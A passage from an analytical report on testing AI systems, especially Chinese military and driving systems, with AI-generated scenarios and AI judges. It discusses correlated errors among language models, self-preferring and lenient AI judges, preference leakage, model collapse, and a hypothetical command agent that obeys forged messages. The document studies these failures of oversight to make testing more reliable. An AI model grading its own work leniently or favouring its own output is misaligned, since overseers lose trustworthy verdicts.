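Now suppose a third type of event makes up 0.01 per cent of real-world events, reducing the ordinary share by the same amount. The system fails half the time when it happens, but the generator never produces it. The true failure rate rises to about 0.025 per cent, while the estimate stays at about 0.02 per cent and so misses a fifth of the failures. Running more tests with this generator would narrow the estimate's margin of error without correcting the estimate.

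A filter like SGCAD's could leave such gaps, and so could the parser that slows down speeding cars. A video model that turns unfamiliar objects into familiar ones also leaves gaps, but these are harder to notice.

#### Estimating the probabilities

Testers can sort the generated scenarios into types, as in the table, and count them instead of finding *q(x)* for every clip. But the scenarios within each type must also be representative. If real near misses in fog begin at distances of 200 to 1,000 metres and the generated ones all begin at 200 metres, the 10 per cent failure rate for rare events is probably too high, and weighting the types cannot correct it.

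The real shares have to come from records. A harbour's tracking data might contain ten near misses in 10,000 crossings, which is consistent with a true share of about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. With the failure rates in the table, the overall failure rate would be between 0.015 and 0.028 per cent. This estimate is uncertain but useful, and more records would narrow the range.

### An adversary who adapts

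In military tests, *p(x)* depends partly on an opponent who wants the system to fail. Suppose an automatic sensor on Hill 12 misses 1 per cent of patrols that approach by road and 40 per cent of those that come from behind the hill. If 5 per cent of patrols in past exercises came from behind, the weighted average is

*0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%*.

Once the enemy discovers the sensor's weakness, it can send every patrol from behind, and the sensor will miss 40 per cent of them. The estimate was correct only for the pattern of attacks before that discovery. The frequency of fog, by contrast, does not depend on how well a boat handles it.

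A military tester should therefore report the result for each kind of attack, along with the worst one, rather than a single average. But identifying the worst case requires someone to judge which attacks an enemy could really carry out. If the route behind the hill crosses a minefield, the enemy may choose the road even though an attack is less likely to succeed there. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the failure rate for several plausible opponents, including one who knows the system's weaknesses.

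#### Scarce combat data

Few records exist that would help to estimate these probabilities. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, long before anyone designed the systems its researchers now want to test. Other countries' wars provide some evidence, but they involved different equipment, terrain and tactics. The surviving records are also uneven, because a unit destroyed in an ambush may leave no account of it.

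A small sample of recorded encounters can miss a tactic that is used fairly often. If a tactic appears in none of 20 encounters, its true share could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a system fails half the time against that tactic, its overall failure rate could be up to 7 percentage points higher than the rate estimated from the records.

Exercises and wargames can fill part of the gap, but weighting test results by the battles recorded on MiaoSuan, for example, would only estimate how often a system fails against wargame players.

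The shortage also affects the other kinds of fidelity, but not equally. A navy can measure how its own boat turns and brakes and could use those measurements to train and check a model, much as the Harbin team did with the lamp. It has far less data on how an enemy vessel appears to a thermal camera, and even less on what the vessel's captain would do under fire. Physics is therefore probably the easiest kind of fidelity for military developers to improve, and frequency the hardest.

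### Testing only to find faults

Testers who only want to find faults can reply that they do not need *p(x)*. If the drone boat's software ignores every vessel approaching from behind, engineers should fix it, however rare such encounters are. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, takes this position and does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. It pairs each unusual route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so the unusual feature is the likely cause of any difference in performance.

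This reply is sound but limited. Retraining Baresi and colleagues' driving systems with the redrawn images reduced misbehaviour in the simulator's original conditions by an average of 35.2 per cent. The redrawn scenes did not have to be as common as real ones for the training to help.

But finding faults still depends on the other three kinds of fidelity. The small car's camera-based software failed all five simulated runs on the obstacle course but none of the real ones, so engineers who trusted the simulator would have spent time on a fault the real car did not have. They can waste less time by reproducing each failure in mixed reality or on a test range before changing the software.

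The reply does not hold when engineers have to choose between repairs, because a repair can cause new failures elsewhere. In the example with two types of event, a software update might make the boat brake at the faintest sign of a hull. The boat would then survive every rare event, but its failure rate in ordinary encounters would rise from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent because it would sometimes stop in front of other traffic.

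| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the generated set | 5.005% | 0.015% |
| Failures in reality | 0.02% | 0.03% |

In the generated tests, the update appears to eliminate almost all failures, but the boat has become 50% more likely to fail in service. Detecting this mistake requires knowing how often the tested scenarios occur in service.

The argument that fault-finding doesn't need scenario probabilities also fails when testers stop finding faults. If another 10,000 generated scenarios reveal nothing new, the software may be good, or the generator may be producing variations on situations the software already handles. A developer can reasonably respond by moving on to sea trials. But an official deciding whether to accept the boat needs to know how often it will fail in service, and estimating that requires the scenario probabilities.

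## When AI systems are used to test other AI systems

A generator can also stop finding failures because it has the same gaps as the system under test. Suppose a command agent was trained on accounts of operations in which messages from friendly units are always genuine. A generator trained on the same accounts will seldom invent a forged message, so testers may never learn that the agent would obey one. Each scenario may be realistic, so checking them one by one for fidelity would not reveal the omission.

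Using AI systems to test other AI systems can be circular, because the generator, the oracle and the system under test lose independence when they share models, data or training history. This sharing does harm only if it makes the test and the system wrong in the same cases. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from studies of language models answering questions, judging answers and testing software.

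### Four forms of circularity

| Form | How it arises | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared origins | The generator and the system under test share a base model or training data | The generator omits situations the system handles badly |
| Self-marking | One model writes the test and judges the result | One misunderstanding affects both the scenario and the verdict |
| Reused scenarios | Developers train and test the system on the same generated scenarios | The system passes because it has practised the test |
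| Feedback | Developers retrain the generator on test results | The generator concentrates on what earlier tests rewarded |

Reused scenarios are the easiest problem to avoid, because developers can set some scenarios aside for testing. This separation is important in the scenarios engineering agenda, which uses designed scenarios for both training and certification. The test scenarios also need to differ meaningfully from the training ones. If a car trained on a scenario where a truck cuts in at 72 km/h, testing it at 73 km/h shows little about how it handles anything new.

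Three hypothetical cases show how the forms combine. In the first, DeepSeek writes scenarios for a command agent built on DeepSeek. Two separate Chinese systems already use DeepSeek-V3 for similar tasks, one to write driving scenes and the other to plan wargame moves. This case clearly involves shared origins. It could also lead to self-marking, because no simple formula can score a battle plan and developers may well use DeepSeek to score one.

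In the second case, a language model tests a conventional autopilot that turns a boat's rudder in proportion to the boat's heading error. The autopilot was not trained on text, so it shares no training data with the model. The testing could still be circular if the model judges its own tests, or if engineers used the same model to write the autopilot's code.

In the third case, a car maker's world model tests driving software trained on recordings from the same fleet. If no car in the fleet has filmed a flooded underpass, neither the world model nor the software has been trained on one. An ordinary program can check for collisions, which avoids self-marking. But the company is likely to reuse generated scenes to train the software and to retrain the world model on the software's failures, because it has good commercial reasons to do both.

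### What shared blind spots would cost

The argument against using AI systems to test other AI systems assumes that models with shared origins make correlated errors and that a generator rarely produces situations it does not represent. If both assumptions are true, a pass is weakest as evidence in the situations where the tested system is most likely to fail.

In a hypothetical example, 100 hazards would cause a system to fail. An independent generator produces 80 of them, and an independent oracle detects 90 per cent of the resulting failures, so testing finds 72. With shared blind spots, the generator produces 40 and the oracle detects half of the resulting failures, so testing finds 20.

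| | Independent | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 72 | 20 |
| Failures that the oracle passes by mistake | 8 | 20 |
| Hazards that never come up | 20 | 60 |

More runs do not help, because the generator produces the same 40 hazards and the oracle makes the same mistakes about them. After engineers fix the 20 known faults, the system passes every test, but 80 hazards remain. With independent tests, 28 would remain.

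Replacing only the oracle would raise the number found from 20 to 36. Replacing only the generator would raise it to 40, and replacing both would raise it to 72.

The example also shows what a clean result is worth. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a particular hazard would defeat the system. If testing finds no such failure, the remaining chance is

*c(1 − d) / (1 − cd)*,

where *c* is the chance before testing and *d* is the share of such failures that testing finds. With independent tests, the chance falls from 50 to 22 per cent. With shared blind spots, it falls only to 44 per cent.

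### Whether related models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time.

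The comparison with random choice overstates the effect of shared origins, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that unrelated models would also pick. A regression gives better evidence. On the first leaderboard, agreement between models was about 7 percentage points higher when they came from the same company and nearly 8 points higher when they had the same base architecture.

More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. A simple version of it is

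*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*,

where models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

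Newer models show no sign of diverging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The effective number of independent judges is roughly

*n / [1 + (n − 1)r]*,

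where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three judges are worth about 1.4.

The premise is true, but strong models from different companies also make similar errors. In the same study, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google models. The correlation between these strong models and smaller open ones was only 0.07, so a difference in capability made errors much more independent than a difference in company did. None of these experiments establishes why strong models make similar errors.

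#### When a model tests its own code

Software testing is closer to scenario generation, because the model has to invent the test. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs and kept only the faulty ones. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one containing only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation found about 14 per cent of the faults, while those written in a new one found about 25 per cent. All five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found fewer faults in the same conversation.

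Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it could see the faulty code and had to check its own work, and 4,374 when it had only the description, but the larger set found fewer faults. Both sets ran about 97 to 98 per cent of the lines of code, so the difference was not visible in ordinary coverage figures.

However, the same model wrote the program and the tests in both conditions, so the experiment measures the harm of seeing faulty code but not of sharing a base model. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), found that faulty code misled models less when they had written it themselves. For scenario generation, the practical lesson is to write tests from the requirements and keep the system's code and plans out of the prompt.

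*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xi'an Jiaotong University, reports results on 1,840 programming-contest problems that fit the argument less well. Models passed their own tests more easily than official ones, as expected if the tests share the models' blind spots. But tests built mainly from models' output missed faults in human-written programs far more often than faults in model-written ones. Human errors were more varied than the models' errors, which were clustered.

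A language model may therefore be better at finding faults typical of models than faults typical of people. This would be an advantage when testing the DeepSeek agent and a disadvantage when testing the conventional autopilot, where the testing is least circular. A test that is independent of the system avoids sharing its mistakes but can still be a poor test.

### Different names, shared ancestry

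A tester might try to avoid shared origins by using one company's model to test another's, but this fails if both learned from a third model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can create such a connection. In August 2026, AsiaOne carried a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers used outputs from American models to train Chinese ones. PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry,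 used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a social-media classifier.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, believes that the researchers are also trying to copy the American models' reasoning steps. If so, the Chinese models could reproduce their ways of reasoning as well as their answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a later review of more than 300 documents from Chinese entities generally, so the practice extends well beyond the military.

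These findings show that models with different names can share ancestry, but not that any particular generator shares ancestry with the system it tests. The cases Reuters describes do not involve writing tests. Some Chinese developers also deny using distillation; Moonshot, for example, rejects an American allegation that it distilled its Kimi K3 model. The clearest example from scenario work is the Beihang team that used GPT-3.5 to write training examples for its equipment-modelling system. A tester who used GPT-3.5 to check that system's output would be relying on the same model that wrote those training examples.

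### Whether a generator can produce what it does not represent

Models that write tests tend to favour familiar cases. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 software tests written by four language models. The tests concentrated on normal inputs and expected events, and mostly left unusual values and exceptions unchecked. These gaps appeared even in tests for simple functions. Human-written tests have this bias too, so it does not come only from the models' training.

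Repeating the process brings diminishing returns when the tests resemble one another. Ma and colleagues derive an approximate limit on the chance of detecting a fault with any number of tests:

*limit = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)*,

where *p* is the average chance that one test reveals the fault and *r* is the correlation between tests. If *p* is 5 per cent and *r* is 0.1, the limit is about 40 per cent, however many tests the generator writes. A hundred independent tests would have a 99 per cent chance of finding the same fault. In their experiments, detection levelled off in the way the formula predicts.

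But the premise needs two qualifications. The first is that a model may be able to describe a hazard it can't handle. DeepSeek can probably list forged messages among the dangers of command if asked, yet an agent built on it might still obey one during a long exercise. A model used for both the tests and the agent could therefore produce a good test of its own weakness.

A generator does not have to understand a failure to find it, since a search program can discover failures that no model predicted. The generator's understanding matters most when a language model writes scenarios from memory and least when a program searches a simulator using real results.

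A pass can be the weakest evidence where the risk is greatest, but only if the generator fails to produce the hazard or the oracle fails to recognise it. A shared base model does not guarantee either failure. Some blind spots also matter little because the situation rarely arises, unless an enemy creates it deliberately. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so an enemy could look for the agent's weaknesses by experimenting on its base model.

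### Models that judge their own work

A model that marks its own output may also score it too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that language models rated their own text higher than other text that people judged equally good. The models also identified their own text more often than chance, and those that were better at identifying it favoured it more strongly.

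Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this apparent self-preference comes from the judging model's uncertainty about hard questions. They took questions that the model had got wrong, replaced its answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and asked it to judge again. If it still accepted the wrong answer, self-preference could not be the reason. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6 per cent of the effect measured in earlier studies, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

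This correction matters less for testing than for the study of how models behave. A model that cannot tell whether a plan is sound may approve a bad one regardless of who wrote it, in which case using another model of similar ability as the judge would help little.

An AI judge can also be lenient towards a "student" model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had larger models compare the small models' answers. Their score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 60 per cent of the wins and the other gives that student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and the first judge's rate is 20 per cent above it.

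| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Its ancestor, through distillation | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was absent on average when Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with a LLaMA model instead of Gemini (an excess of −0.1 per cent). Much of the effect seems to depend on writing style. In a later test, rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

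This suggests separating the evaluation of text from checks on measurable results. An AI judge that reads a command agent's written plan may reward familiar phrasing. A program that checks whether two boats came within 150 metres of each other avoids this bias because it only measures distance.

### Retraining the generator on its own output

Feedback becomes dangerous when generated scenarios replace real ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare events disappear first. If an event makes up one in 1,000 cases, a training set of 1,000 generated examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on a set without the event cannot learn it, and neither can the next model if it is trained only on the first model's output.

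The team also repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text from the previous version. Its error measure worsened from about 20 to 28 when later rounds used no original data, but only slightly when each round kept a random 10 per cent of that data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that collapse is inevitable when generated data replaces all real data in every round. Developers who keep adding to a pool of real recordings face a much smaller problem.

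Counting the scenarios of each type can miss losses within a type. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, some of them deliberately perturbed. More than a fifth of its output still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Similarly, a test set could keep its quota of "near misses in fog" while losing those most typical of real encounters.

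Feedback from the carrier-deck filter may narrow the range of incidents by rewarding those that look reasonable. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses feedback to widen the range of scenarios. The method, from Tsinghua University, treats each tested scenario as the centre of a small sphere in a space of parameters. It moves new spheres away from existing ones, so each round explores combinations that earlier rounds did not cover. Ge and colleagues also intend developers to improve the vehicle after each round and then test it on new scenarios.

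This reduces the danger of both feedback and reused scenarios, but it covers only the parameters that the engineers chose and assumes that every scenario within a sphere would have the same result.

### Remedies

#### Unrelated models

Adding judges from other companies, the usual advice, helps little if their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model did practically as well as all nine together.

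Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two "decision models", a different kind of automated judge, made mistakes in many of the same places as language models. Combining strong and weak models works better by Hossain and colleagues' measure of independence, as adding five smaller open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three best-known models alone.

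Before treating models as independent, testers should use cases with known answers to measure how often the models err on the same ones. Some Chinese results show why it is unwise to infer this from the models' family names. In the Zhengzhou air-defence experiments, a larger Qwen model's plans did worse against the tuned Qwen opponent than DeepSeek's did. Belonging to the same family did not make the test easy, probably because the opponent had been trained on the simulator's own records.

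#### Rules and simulators

When a physical simulator uses a fixed oracle, the verdict does not depend on any language model. Ge and colleagues count a scenario as a failure if the time to collision falls to a set threshold or the car brakes too hard, and anyone can inspect and repeat that judgement.

Fixed rules have limits too. Under this one, a car that brakes hard to save a pedestrian would fail. It is also hard to write a rule for whether a commander should have believed a message. Given what Konstantinou and colleagues found, engineers who ask a language model to write the rules should do so before it sees the system's output.

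#### Real incidents

Records of real failures can supply hazards that no generator proposed. Ma and colleagues applied the same idea to software. They gave a language model both correct programs and incorrect ones written by people, then used a correct program as the oracle. The resulting tests detected 90.6 per cent of the faulty programs, but they caught every known faulty program for only 32.6 per cent of the programming problems.

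Developers can also hold back some incidents to estimate what share of hazards a generator misses. If it independently produces 20 of 50 held-back hazards, it covers about 40 per cent of such hazards, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 28 to 54 per cent. The incidents must be absent from the training data of both the generator and the system under test. Published accident reports rarely meet this condition, because language models have probably been trained on them.

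#### Red teams and physical trials

A human red team tries to defeat the system instead of reviewing scenarios written by a model. People's errors are more varied than models' errors in Ma and colleagues' data, which suggests that people would also have different ideas. But people also favour normal cases when they write tests, and the engineers who designed a system may repeat their own assumptions. Outsiders rewarded for finding failures are a better choice, provided they don't get most of their ideas from the model under test.

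Physical trials replace the simulator's assumptions with real water, roads and sensors, but they do not make the choice of scenarios independent. In the 100-hazard example, perfect trials of every scenario the shared generator produced would find 40 failures and leave the other 60 hazards untested.

#### What Chinese researchers already use

| Remedy | Use in Chinese work |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models | Limited. The Zhengzhou team did not let GLM-5 oppose its own plans, but did not measure shared errors |
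| Rules and simulators | Common in vehicle research, including the work by Ge and colleagues, and in some military simulation |
| Held-back real incidents | Partial. Some vehicle teams test on separate recordings, and Ma and colleagues use real human errors in software |
| Human red teams | Little public evidence. Experts have reviewed generated carrier-deck incidents, which is a different task |
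| Physical trials | Established in parallel testing of cars and in boat tests that use a real hull |

The remedies are most developed for cars and boats, because a program can often measure their failures. They matter more for a DeepSeek command agent, since DeepSeek could easily end up both writing the agent's test scenarios and grading its plans, but they are also harder to provide. No distance threshold can identify a bad order, real command failures are scarce and secret, and an exercise tests only the deceptions its organisers think of. An outside red team of experienced officers, free to forge messages and withhold information, would probably be the best place to start.
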